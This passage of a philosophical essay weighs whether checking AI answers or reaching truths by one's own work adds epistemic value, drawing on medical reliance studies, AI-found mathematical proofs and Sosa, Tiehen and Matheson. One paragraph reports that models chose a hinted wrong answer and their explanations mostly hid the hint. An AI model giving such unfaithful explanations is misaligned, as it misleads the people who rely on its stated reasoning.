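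The evidence that trained people are better at catching such errors is less clear than one might expect. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert looked for factual errors in answers to questions about medication. The expert reported errors in 55.7 per cent of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 45.7 per cent and the advanced evaluator in 32.9 per cent. Each level seems to have had only one evaluator, and the three often disagreed about which answers were wrong.

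Experts can also be misled. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI model's answer with its sources. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

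### Answers whose steps nobody can follow

A physician can ask a colleague how she reached a diagnosis and look for a mistake in her reasoning. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, argues that people can't do this with AI models. He borrows the term "epistemic opacity" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque if the person relying on its result can't follow the steps that led to it in the time available. Schliesser thinks that answers from such a process are fragile, so at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check them. As AI solves the easier problems, answers to the remaining ones get harder to check, and the people who can check them become more valuable.

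Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve this. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three leading 2025 models medical exam questions with a hint that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time, and two of the three almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. A reader of those two models' explanations would usually have seen medical reasons for the answer and no sign that the hint had produced it.

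Schliesser anticipates the reply that machines could do the checking. He answers that those machines would be opaque too, and would need people to maintain and repair them. He compares the problem to that of a ruler who can't watch a whole population and so appoints officials, whom he can't watch either.

People without training seem able to check some kinds of answers. If an AI model reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it. Computers can check formal proofs in a similarly mechanical way. In cases like these, nobody needs to follow the steps that led to the answer, and the check is simple enough that it doesn't need a further check of the same kind.

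Most medical advice isn't like that, but an opaque source can still have a track record. Schliesser grants that human minds are often opaque to each other, and patients trust a physician's intuition even though she can't list the steps behind it. In one respect the novice is better off with an AI model than with Goldman's experts, because a model can be tested on many cases before anyone relies on it. Xia tested eight models on 400 cases in two languages, and a juror can't test an expert witness that way. But the novice has to check that the record is for the kind of use he has in mind. In Bean and colleagues' study, users sometimes scored below 20 per cent with models that scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the relevant conditions.

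### Corrections that lower accuracy

Checking an answer is only useful if the checker's corrections do more good than harm. Let *a* be the share of a source's answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers that the user keeps, and *r* the share of wrong answers that the user puts right. The user's accuracy is then

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*r*

which is higher than *a* only if the user corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones.

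*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports how people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI model that was right 60 per cent of the time. With the most effective kind of help, an explanation from the model, they agreed with 89.2 per cent of its right answers and recovered from 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones. At these rates, they would get about 73 per cent of the questions right, compared with 60 per cent if they accepted every answer. With a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, the same rates would give them a score of only 87 per cent. Once the model's accuracy exceeded about 81 per cent, they would do better to accept all its answers. They might learn to defer more to a better model, but then they would also catch fewer of its mistakes.

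The same thing happened to the trained physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. The model helped them a good deal, since they had scored 70.8 per cent by themselves. But the reported counts imply that the physicians were right in 608 of 736 cases (82.6 per cent) after seeing the model's answers, while the model was right in 644 (87.5 per cent). They avoided 31 of its 92 mistakes but got 67 cases wrong that it had got right.

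These sums treat all mistakes as equally bad. A physician who catches one missed blood clot may do more good than the harm she causes by getting several minor questions wrong. But anyone who defends her training as a safeguard has to show that her corrections do more good than harm overall, which gets harder as models improve.

### Who has to be able to check

Someone still has to find out how reliable a source is. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors to determine the right answers to ten scenarios, and Xia could score the models only because a hospital had already diagnosed the patients. New diseases, treatments and models will require more of this work. Observable outcomes can replace some of it, but not in cases like the borderline thyroid.

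So the critic's argument gives a good reason for a society to have trained people, and Schliesser may well be right that their skills will become more valuable. It gives a much weaker reason for everyone who uses an answer to be one of them. If checking gets harder as AI improves, fewer people will be able to do it usefully, however long the others train. (Whether enough people would still train is the problem of the shared supply of experts again.)

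When a physician and a layperson get the same correct answer from a source, the physician has an advantage because she might have noticed if it had been wrong. The size of this advantage depends partly on how reliable the source is. If the source is wrong once in a hundred times and she catches a third of its mistakes, her training saves her from a false belief in about one case in three hundred. The cases in which she wrongly rejects a correct answer have to be subtracted from this benefit.

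A layperson needs less than ten years of medical training. He should mention everything that has changed recently, list the medicines he takes, and find out how well the model does with people like him. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study seems to have invented a test. They deliberately held back some information about the case, waited for the model to suggest a condition, and then used that information to check the suggestion.

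## Mathematics, where proofs can be had without being understood

Checking that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes seconds, but finding those factors may take several minutes. Many answers in mathematics are much easier to check than to find, so it is a good place to see what work adds to information. A theorem follows from axioms, the basic assumptions that mathematicians already accept, so in one standard sense it adds no new information, even though finding a proof can take centuries.

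### A question that contains its answer

The mathematician Carl Pomerance often tells audiences about a high-school contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051. He could have divided it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until something worked, but he suspected that there was a clever way. In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reprints, he says that he spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. The clever way is to notice that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100:

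8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Pomerance lacked information in the everyday sense, since he didn't know that the factors are 83 and 97, but he lacked none in the formal sense that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Shannon measured information by how far a message narrows down the possibilities. Learning something that had a probability of *p* gives log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a message that halves the possibilities gives one bit.

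Suppose the person who set the problem had picked two different two-digit primes at random. There are 21 such primes, which make 210 pairs, so identifying the pair would take log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits. No two pairs have the same product, so Pomerance had all 7.7 bits once he heard "8,051". He still had to find the factors, which would have taken 23 divisions if he had tried each prime in turn.

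Learning a theorem also gives zero bits of information, because a theorem is true in every case in which the axioms are true and so rules out none of those cases. The work lies in finding a proof. Checking one string of symbols is quick, and a computer could in principle find any proof by trying every possible string. But for a proof 1,000 bits long, it would have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which would take far longer than the universe has existed. Kurt Gödel wrote in a 1956 letter that if a much faster way of searching existed, machines could replace "the mental effort of the mathematician" on yes-or-no questions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the letter in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Most experts believe that no method is fast enough to do this for every theorem, though nobody has proved it.

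### Measuring the work

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of what a bit count leaves out. The logical depth of a message is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description, or from one almost as short. A record of a thousand coin tosses is shallow, because it has no description much shorter than itself and the computer only has to copy it out. A thousand zeros are shallow too, because a short program prints them quickly. A table of the Moon's position on every night for a century is deeper, because it can be described briefly by the laws of motion and a few starting positions, but producing it from them takes a lot of calculation. Bennett thought the value of such a message lies in the work its sender did and its reader doesn't have to repeat.

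The factors of a large number are deep in a similar sense for someone who already has the number. In the 1870s the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers give 8,616,460,799 when multiplied, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079. (The trick for 8,051 works here too. Jevons's number is 92,880² − 3,199², and a patient reader could have found those squares after 56 attempts.)

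Bennett's measure, unlike Shannon's, gives a precise sense in which working out a consequence adds to what one already had. This supports people who value hard work, but it doesn't show that the person who did the work is better off than the person who receives the result. Anyone who reads Jevons's two factors can confirm them with one multiplication, and sailors used tables of the Moon to avoid calculating its position. On Bennett's account, the work is valuable to readers because someone else has done it for them.

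### What a bare answer leaves out

Someone who learns only that 8,051 is 83 × 97 is no better prepared to factor 8,633, but a person who has seen the difference-of-squares trick may notice that 8,633 is 16 less than 93², which gives 89 × 97.

Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable amount of time. Most people have such a method for multiplying but not for factoring. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people could say fairly quickly whether 43 × 37 is 1,591, but far fewer could name the prime factors of 1,591, even though the two answers have the same content. So it is hard to say whether people who can do the multiplication already know the factors.

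This also explains why mathematicians in 2011 called 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 the largest known prime. The phrase "the first prime after that one" picks out a larger prime just as exactly, but they had no efficient way to work out its digits.

Aaronson acknowledges that his suggestion faces a problem because every question belongs to many families. It is hard to tell whether a large number is prime, but easy to tell that 432,150 isn't once one notices that it ends in 0. A person therefore needs a quick method for some family of questions and must also recognise that the question at hand belongs to it. Pomerance presumably knew how to factor a difference of two squares but didn't see that he was looking at one, much as the physics student with the falling block didn't see that he had an energy problem. Aaronson doesn't think his suggestion comes close to a full theory of knowledge.

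If he is right, someone who has only the answer may lack both the method and the ability to see where it applies. But his account doesn't require her to have found the method herself. Anyone who remembers some algebra could learn it from one sentence about squares.

### What mathematicians wanted from Thurston

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof caused a long controversy. William Thurston argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that this had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and that people also wanted to understand the proof. He compares them to new computer users who print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

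Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, supports this with the history of two fields he worked in. As a young man he proved a series of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He published the main ones in a difficult style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", though he thought many approachable questions remained. He believed that by 1994 few people understood the subject nearly as well as the specialists had when he was working on it.

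Thurston took a different approach when he turned to the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. He proposed the geometrization conjecture about them and proved it for a large class of spaces, but he was slow to publish proofs and spent his time explaining his way of thinking. He sent notes to about 1,200 people. Readers often replied that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of one section. The field flourished, and other people found their own proofs of his theorem.

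This account rests on Thurston's own recollections, and he had his own practice to defend. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his geometrization work as an example of speculative mathematics, and that he never fully published the proof. As Thurston himself says, the two fields also differed in how much credit was left for others. People may have left foliations because they couldn't follow the proofs, which would be a loss of understanding, or only because they saw few famous theorems left to prove.

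Jaffe and Quinn warn in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston should be careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need. Some mathematicians may mainly need results they can rely on. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. An engineer who uses a theorem to design a bridge doesn't need to know its proof, and is in much the same position as a physician who looks up a drug dose.

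But even if Thurston is right about what mathematicians want, his story doesn't show that they have to discover things for themselves. They wanted his way of thinking, and he gave it to them by teaching. How long this took depended on what they already knew. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true.

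### A proof in seventeen million lines

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof could exist only if somebody understood it well enough to write it down. The Riemann hypothesis shows how far this has changed. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It is that all the zeros of a particular function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

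On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced that they had run several checking programs on the code and found every step valid.

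The proof of the Riemann hypothesis added no information by Shannon's measure, since the hypothesis already followed from the axioms, but by any ordinary standard it settled the most famous open question in mathematics. Yet nobody had read the code through, and McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge said a written version would run to 60,000 pages. He suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

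De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, they can go through it and see for themselves. That requires a proof to be intelligible and experts to be able to share its ideas. In practice, someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was trusting Lean and the people who ran the checks.

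Trust of this kind isn't new in mathematics. Thurston says that others accepted his theorem partly because they trusted him and the experts he had talked to, but those experts had followed his ideas. With the Riemann hypothesis, Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority ended with a computer that had checked the steps, rather than a person who had the evidence. That check seems to me a perfectly good reason to believe the theorem, and probably a better one than most mathematicians have for most of the theorems they quote, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

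Mathematicians may soon have many proofs like this. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a test called First Proof, in which experts graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the ten, at least one AI system produced a solution that was flawless or needed only minor changes, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao also reports that a database of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős contains dozens of AI-written proofs. Several people who submitted these proofs said they weren't qualified to judge whether the proofs were correct.

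### Studying a finished proof

The state Buzzard described didn't last long. McBurnett lists what happened over the next ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its previous length, and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation and then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola, of Arizona State University, produced a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to a more general version of the hypothesis, though its result depends on three published theorems. On 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne discuss the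 proof.

An account can be readable without anyone having understood it, and AI models wrote much of this material. But the material suggests, in answer to De Toffoli and Duede, that a proof unintelligible at first can become intelligible once people have shortened and explained it.

Two other AI proofs provide better evidence of understanding. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the main technique a week later and disproved another major conjecture. Handling new cases is one of the usual tests of understanding, and these researchers passed it using a technique they hadn't found themselves.

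OpenAI later released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the claim that even approximate solutions to certain puzzles are hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied the proof closely with several colleagues and the AI model GPT-6 Astra. By early November she was giving two-hour technical talks on it. Aaronson wrote on his blog that she now probably understands the proof as well as anyone.

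This should not be very surprising, because mathematicians have always learned most of what they understand from other people's work. Thurston lists seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, and what a curve looks like under a more and more powerful microscope. He didn't invent any of them, but he remembers taking in each one as something new and spending "a good deal of mental time and effort" practising it and reconciling it with the others. Learners have to do this work themselves, and they can do it equally well with an idea from a machine.

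But the people in these examples were already experts. Moshkovitz could learn from the proof because she knew the field, and most people would get nothing from her talks. Tao wants to restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians, because producing correct homework doesn't achieve the purpose of training.

### What the helicopter leaves out

*No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* quotes a February 2026 interview with The Atlantic in which Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops people at their destination. He said that "you miss all the benefits of the journey itself" and that the destination is only part of the value of solving these problems.

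Some of what people miss is the credit for proving a theorem. McBurnett describes an analogy from the mathematician Pavel Etingof and his colleague Slava Gerovitch, in which strangers with a philosopher's stone arrive in a city that uses gold as money. Once anyone can make gold, it no longer works as money, and the fame of proving a theorem first may lose its value in the same way. Mathematicians would care a good deal about that loss, but it wouldn't be a loss of epistemic value.

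The journey also has epistemic benefits, which Tao's later essay helps identify. Someone who finds a proof learns which approaches fail and where the difficulty lies. Authors can pass some of this on by describing their false starts, but AI companies reveal little about how their models reach a proof. Tao also notes that a human author's struggles leave traces in the text, such as an unusually careful lemma (a minor result that the main proof relies on) or a paragraph the author has clearly rewritten several times. These traces show readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs can be so smooth that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, which makes the proofs "easy to read and hard to learn from".

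This is a good point about how to write proofs, but it doesn't show that readers benefit from difficulty itself. A marginal note marking the hard step would give them much of the same guidance. Tao's own example is stronger. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, writing frustrated comments on them, and in doing so came to understand how Bourgain thought. An easier version might have taught him the theorems but not the way of thinking, or it might have taught him both in half the time. We can't tell which from one person's memory.

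In the long run, mathematicians try to remove difficulty. Tao thinks the most valuable stage of work on a theorem is the last, when people find its "right proof rather than its first proof" and put it in the textbooks. Thurston mentions that the single word "manifold" now replaces a long condition about coordinates and ten determinants. Alpöge goes further and says any real difficulty is a sign that mathematicians' present concepts are "just dumb at the moment". If these efforts succeed, later students will reach the same theorem with much less work and may understand it better than the person who first proved it.

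Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly alone. Suppose a student fifty years from now masters a much simpler proof in a month. She can explain every step, she knows which approaches fail and why, and she can apply the ideas to new problems as well as he could. If Wiles still has something of epistemic value that she lacks, it must come from finding the proof himself or from how hard it was to find.

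## Whether a truth reached by one's own work is better than one received

The German dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing might have preferred Wiles's seven years of work to the theorem they produced. In the 1770s Lessing published parts of a manuscript by the scholar Hermann Samuel Reimarus, who argued that the disciples had invented the resurrection of Jesus. An opponent defended the gospel story, and Lessing answered him in *A rejoinder* (1778). There he imagines that God holds all truth in his right hand and only the everlasting striving after truth in his left, "with the risk that I should always and everlastingly be mistaken" (quoted in Frei, 1974, *Religious Transformation in the later Eighteenth Century*). In the German, being mistaken is a condition of the gift, not just a risk. When God tells him to choose, Lessing humbly takes the left hand.

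Lessing gives his reason in lines from the same work, reprinted in WIST (2015), an online collection of quotations. He says a person's worth lies in the pains he has taken to reach the truth, because searching for it extends his powers and possessing it doesn't. But by that reasoning, someone who got the same powers another way has missed nothing. The agency claim also compares two people who hold the same truth, one who worked it out and one who got it from somebody else. Lessing's choice isn't a fair test of that claim, since whoever takes the left hand may never reach any truth.

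### The work of the intellect

Sosa's *The Place of Truth in Epistemology* opens with a passage in which Aristotle asks whether the chief good lies in possessing something or in using it. A man can possess virtue while asleep, but the crown at the Olympic Games goes to those who compete, not to whoever is strongest.

Sosa thinks that when a person reasons her way to a true belief, her reasoning has two kinds of value besides the truth of the belief. He calls both "praxical". Her reasoning is valuable as a means, because it produced a true belief. It can also be valuable for its own sake, because being responsible for one's true beliefs is part of living well.

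In *The IKEA Effect & the Production of Epistemic Goods*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen describes the comparison Sosa uses to support the first kind of value. Suppose pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake. One evening, the pleasure of a good dinner puts a man in a good mood. On another evening, he enjoys the same dinner just as much, but something unrelated puts him in the same good mood. Sosa holds that the first dinner was better because it brought about a further pleasure.

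That may be true of the dinner but not of the evening. If only pleasure matters, the two evenings are equally good because they contain the same pleasures. Likewise, reasoning that leads to a truth may be better than reasoning that doesn't, without making the reasoner better off than someone who holds the same truth for another reason. The agency claim is about the person, so it depends on Sosa's second kind of value.

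Here Sosa relies mainly on what people would prefer. He thinks "passive reception of truth" is either not a human good or not the most important one. Sosa (2021) later imagines, in *On Veritism. Pritchard’s Defense*, that Big Brother brainwashes us into believing everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Even if all of it is true, we didn't reach these truths through our own competence, and Sosa thinks this matters.

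Most people would agree, but the example is a stronger objection to brainwashing than to being told things. Big Brother's victims would have believed a false encyclopedia just as readily. A woman who consults the *Britannica* because she knows its editors check their facts is using her own ability to tell a good source from a bad one, even though she doesn't discover the facts herself.

### Good coffee from a bad machine

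The swamping problem threatens any view that a belief's origins add to its value. Linda Zagzebski, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, compares true beliefs to cups of coffee. A good cup from a machine that nearly always makes good coffee is no better than an equally good cup from a machine that usually makes bad coffee. Reliability matters because it makes good coffee more likely, so it adds nothing to a cup that is already good. The truth of a belief seems to swamp the value of a reliable source in the same way, and it might also swamp the value of having worked the truth out oneself.

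Even if they succeed, some replies don't support the agency claim. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson argue that a person who gets a truth from a reliable source will probably get more truths from it later. But someone with a different past could be just as likely to get more truths. Zagzebski herself replies by counting a belief's source as part of the knowledge, much as we judge an act partly by its motive, but that rules out comparing people who reached the same end state in different ways.

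J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis attack the principle behind the coffee example, which is that a feature valuable only as a means to something adds nothing once that thing is present. They argue that anyone who accepts this should also accept that the feature adds nothing once the thing has failed to appear. A bad cup of coffee would then be no better for having come from a reliable machine. Since every belief is either true or false, having good reasons for a belief would never make it better. A detective who carefully followed the evidence to the wrong suspect would hold a belief no better than one who picked the same name out of a hat. Other philosophers have criticised this argument, but it suggests that the principle is too strong.

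Berit Brogaard's reply helps Sosa most. She says the coffee argument assumes that two things with the same intrinsic features must be equally valuable, and Princess Diana's dress seems to be a counterexample. If people can value a dress for its own sake because of who owned it, perhaps they can value a belief for its own sake because of who worked it out.

This shows only that the agency claim could be true. It also raises the question of what kind of value the origin adds. A man may treasure the coffee his six-year-old daughter makes him on his birthday more than a better cup from a café, and he would be right to. A belief that someone worked out for herself might be precious to her in the same way without being any better as knowledge.

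### Directions to the Sears Tower

Jennifer Lackey describes a visitor who arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to find the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city well, tells him that it is two blocks east. The visitor now knows where the tower is, but most of the credit for his getting it right belongs to the passer-by. Lackey offers this as a counterexample to Sosa's view that anyone who knows something deserves credit for believing the truth. Sosa replies that the visitor deserves partial credit. Lackey agrees that he deserves some, since he wouldn't have asked just anyone, but she doesn't think it is enough to make his knowledge his own achievement.

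On the traditional view of another example, a person can also deserve credit for a true belief without having knowledge. A driver sees a barn and believes it is a barn. Unknown to him, all the other barns in the county are painted fronts. He deserves credit for his true belief because he reached it through good eyesight, but many philosophers have said he was too lucky to know, though in one study more than 80 per cent of participants said he did know. So the agency claim doesn't have to explain why knowledge is valuable, and it could be true even if Sosa is wrong about what knowledge is.

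Tiehen takes this route. He leaves the dispute about knowledge alone and keeps the idea that credit comes in degrees. The visitor is like someone who orders a finished bookshelf online, whereas the passer-by is like someone who has built one. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who reaches a true belief by using her own intellectual abilities gains something of epistemic value besides the truth.
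2. The greater her own share in bringing the belief about, the more of this value she gains.
3. So a person with fewer true beliefs can have more of this value, if more of those beliefs are largely her own work.
4. This value is great enough to make up for the loss of some truths.
5. So she can rationally prefer fewer truths that are more her own, even if epistemic value is all she cares about.

Tiehen takes premise 1 from Sosa. He thinks premise 2 follows naturally, because it would be strange to value truths that are the work of one's intellect but not care whether one did most of the work or hardly any. He has no exact way to measure a person's share of the work, and he doesn't say how many truths it would be reasonable to give up. He also thinks it would be absurd to refuse directions on principle, like insisting on growing all one's own food and making all one's own tools.

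To test premise 1, suppose that Lackey's visitor has a twin brother who works out where the tower is from a map in the station. Ten years later, all that either remembers about the trip is that the tower is two blocks east. If premise 1 is true, the twin has gained something that the visitor missed, but it is hard to believe that either of them should care. A defender of the premise can say that finding a building on a map is a trivial achievement, so it has very little value rather than none. A fairer test would use a bigger achievement.

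### A life of received truths

To support premise 4, Tiehen asks readers to choose between lives. In one choice, you can keep all your true beliefs but play no part in producing them, because your brain produces them and your thoughts no longer cause anything. Or you can stay as you are, except that you miscount and believe that Idaho borders five states when it borders six. Tiehen would much rather miscount. So would most people, but a mind that caused nothing would also lose the ability to decide what to do. Tiehen asks readers to set such losses aside, which is hard to do.

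The other choice is closer to ordinary life. It involves the Einstein-like thinker, whom Tiehen calls A+, and the assistant, Alackey (a pun on Lackey's name), who understands everything equally well but only because A+ explained it to him. Tiehen adds A, an ordinary person such as the reader, who has fewer true beliefs than either. It would be best to be A+, but if that isn't possible, Tiehen would rather be A than Alackey, because he wants to produce truths and not only receive them.

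This is a surprising preference, since Alackey understands far more than A does. But to test the agency claim, we need Alackey to match A+ in ability too. Suppose two equally brilliant physicists share a house. One wakes at five, always solves the day's problem before the other gets up, and is ready to explain it to him at breakfast. He understands everything she understands and could have worked out any of it himself, so it is much less obvious that an ordinary person is better off as a knower than he is.

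Tiehen also says both that Alackey gets his beliefs just as the visitor gets directions and that he comes to understand them, and these claims are in tension. To understand why spacetime is curved, Alackey has to follow the reasoning and connect it with other things he knows, and A+ can't do that for him. Afterwards he would still believe that spacetime is curved even if A+ turned out to be a fraud. He first heard the idea from A+, but his own grasp of the argument now sustains the belief, so if his share in the belief includes what sustains it, that share is large.

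The physician discovered almost none of the medicine she knows. If only discovery counted, ten years of learning from professors and textbooks would have given her hardly any of the value that Sosa and Tiehen describe. If working through other people's reasons also counts, her training gave her a great deal of it, but the layperson can get some by working through a good explanation at home. Her clearest advantage is in the diagnosis, which she worked out from the symptoms and the blood test, while he read his on a screen.

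### God and his confidant

Someone could accept that independent thinking is valuable but say it mostly benefits other people. Allan Hazlett argues that beliefs formed without deferring to others have social value. Suppose three people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they think independently, the majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time, but if two of them copy the third, it will be right only 70 per cent of the time. Hazlett adds that democratic decisions are more legitimate when citizens bring their own beliefs to the debate.

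Tiehen replies with a case that Charles Taliaferro introduced and Zagzebski later used. In it, God knows all truths through his own cognitive power. A confidant also knows all truths, but only because God worked them out and told him. Taliaferro and Zagzebski think God is the better knower. The difference can't be social, because a group that always defers to God will never be wrong, and nobody thinks the confidant should be able to outvote God.

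The confidant lacks the power to find things out, so he would learn nothing new if God stopped talking to him. Taliaferro uses the case to argue that omniscience requires more than knowing every truth. Suppose that God shares this power with the confidant too, but always speaks first, so that the confidant never needs it. Some people will still feel that God is the better knower because he did the work, but the case is now less persuasive, since much of its force came from the difference in power.

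Another of Tiehen's arguments is stronger if we hold the end state fixed. He imagines that every belief he has worked hard on is false and that all his true beliefs come from other people. His version suggests that he is a bad thinker, which is a defect in his end state. Suppose instead that two detectives are equally good. A corrupt clerk keeps planting evidence in one detective's files, so she gets every case wrong and learns the truth from the newspaper years later. The other solves all of hers. When they retire, they know the same facts about all the cases and have the same skills. Most people would say the second detective had the better career, even if the first one's mistakes harmed nobody.

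This is probably the best evidence for the agency claim, but it may show only that succeeding at one's life's work is good, whether that work is inquiry or gardening. If so, the second detective's life would have gone better without her being any better off as a knower.

### Frogs and cranes

People may prefer truths they have reached themselves only because they value things more when they have made them. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) asked people in a student centre to fold an origami frog or crane and then bid up to a dollar to keep it. The researchers drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and kept the origami, so people did best by bidding exactly what it was worth to them.

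| Who bid, and for what | Average bid |
| --- | --- |
| Folders, for their own origami | 23 cents |
| Other people, for the same origami | 5 cents |
| Other people, for origami by experienced folders | 27 cents |

There were 106 participants in all. In a follow-up, 14 students bid 19 cents on average for cranes they had folded, and guessed that other students would bid 21 cents. So they seem to have thought their cranes were good, and not just to have become attached to them. The effect also appeared with plain storage boxes, which leave no room for personal taste. People who assembled a box bid 78 cents for it, while those who got one ready-made bid 48 cents. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original finding and attributes it to a feeling of ownership.

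If people overvalue a crumpled frog because they folded it, they may overvalue a truth because they worked it out. Tiehen answers that it isn't irrational to prefer your own frog. The mistake is thinking it is nearly as good as an expert's and that other people will pay accordingly. Similarly, a person can value a belief as her own work, as long as she doesn't think her work makes it more likely to be true. He suggests that conspiracy theorists who have "done their own research" often think it does. Their beliefs also lack the value he is defending, because only true beliefs have it.

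This is a good defence of the preference, but it leaves doubt about what the preference shows. Tiehen suggests that readers think of A as themselves, or as him. They might then prefer to be A rather than Alackey simply because A's beliefs feel like their own, whether or not producing truths has any epistemic value. The example of God and his confidant is less open to this suspicion, since the reader is neither of them, and the people who bid on someone else's frog weren't moved by the work that had gone into it.

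Norton and colleagues also found that people who built a small Lego model bid about twice as much for it as for a model their partner had built. When people had to take their model apart before bidding, the difference was no longer statistically significant. So the work of building a model seems to have raised its value to the builder only when the model was left intact.

### Why think for yourself when someone else knows better

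The agency claim would be most useful to people who could easily get the answer from an expert. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, asks what they gain by thinking through a question themselves. In one example, Luna learns from a chemist friend that caffeine has the formula C₈H₁₀N₄O₂. She could try to work this out from measurements, but she would be more likely to get it wrong than to improve on her friend's answer. Similarly, someone who wants a complicated dessert to turn out well should probably let Martha Stewart make it if she offers.

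Matheson replies that thinking a question through can give a novice something besides the answer. Dana, a logic student, believes that one of De Morgan's laws is valid because her professor told her so. The law implies, for example, that "it isn't both cold and wet" is equivalent to "either it isn't cold or it isn't wet". Later she thinks it through and sees why it is valid, so she now understands something she previously only knew.

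Thinking about the evidence for a belief also helps people respond to news about that evidence. Suppose Bill believes butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. When he hears that a certain group of studies was seriously flawed, he can't tell whether his source relied on them. If he had looked at the evidence himself, he might have known.

People can gain something from working on a question even when they fail to answer it. In one example, Pam spends a summer on the question of what makes someone the same person over time. Because the experts are deeply divided, she never reaches an answer she is justified in believing, but she learns the main arguments and may become humbler about her own abilities.

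People can work through a question themselves and still accept the expert's answer. Luna can accept the formula and then try the calculation to see how it works, just as an amateur baker can practise the recipe and still serve Martha Stewart's dessert. Matheson also warns that demanding evidence before believing someone can be insulting. For example, if your partner says the dogs have been fed, you should normally believe it.

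This is sensible advice, but it doesn't support the agency claim. Understanding, the ability to handle new evidence and a better intellectual character are all results of thinking, and Matheson gives no reason to believe that people would be worse off if they could get them in some other way. He quotes Zagzebski's suggestion that people may need autonomy to gain understanding "not because there is something allegedly better about the autonomous understander" but because they can only get understanding on their own. That suggestion is a version of the causal claim. It is also hard to reconcile with her view that God is a better knower than his confidant, unless God is better because of his power rather than because he did the work.

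### Contribution without strain

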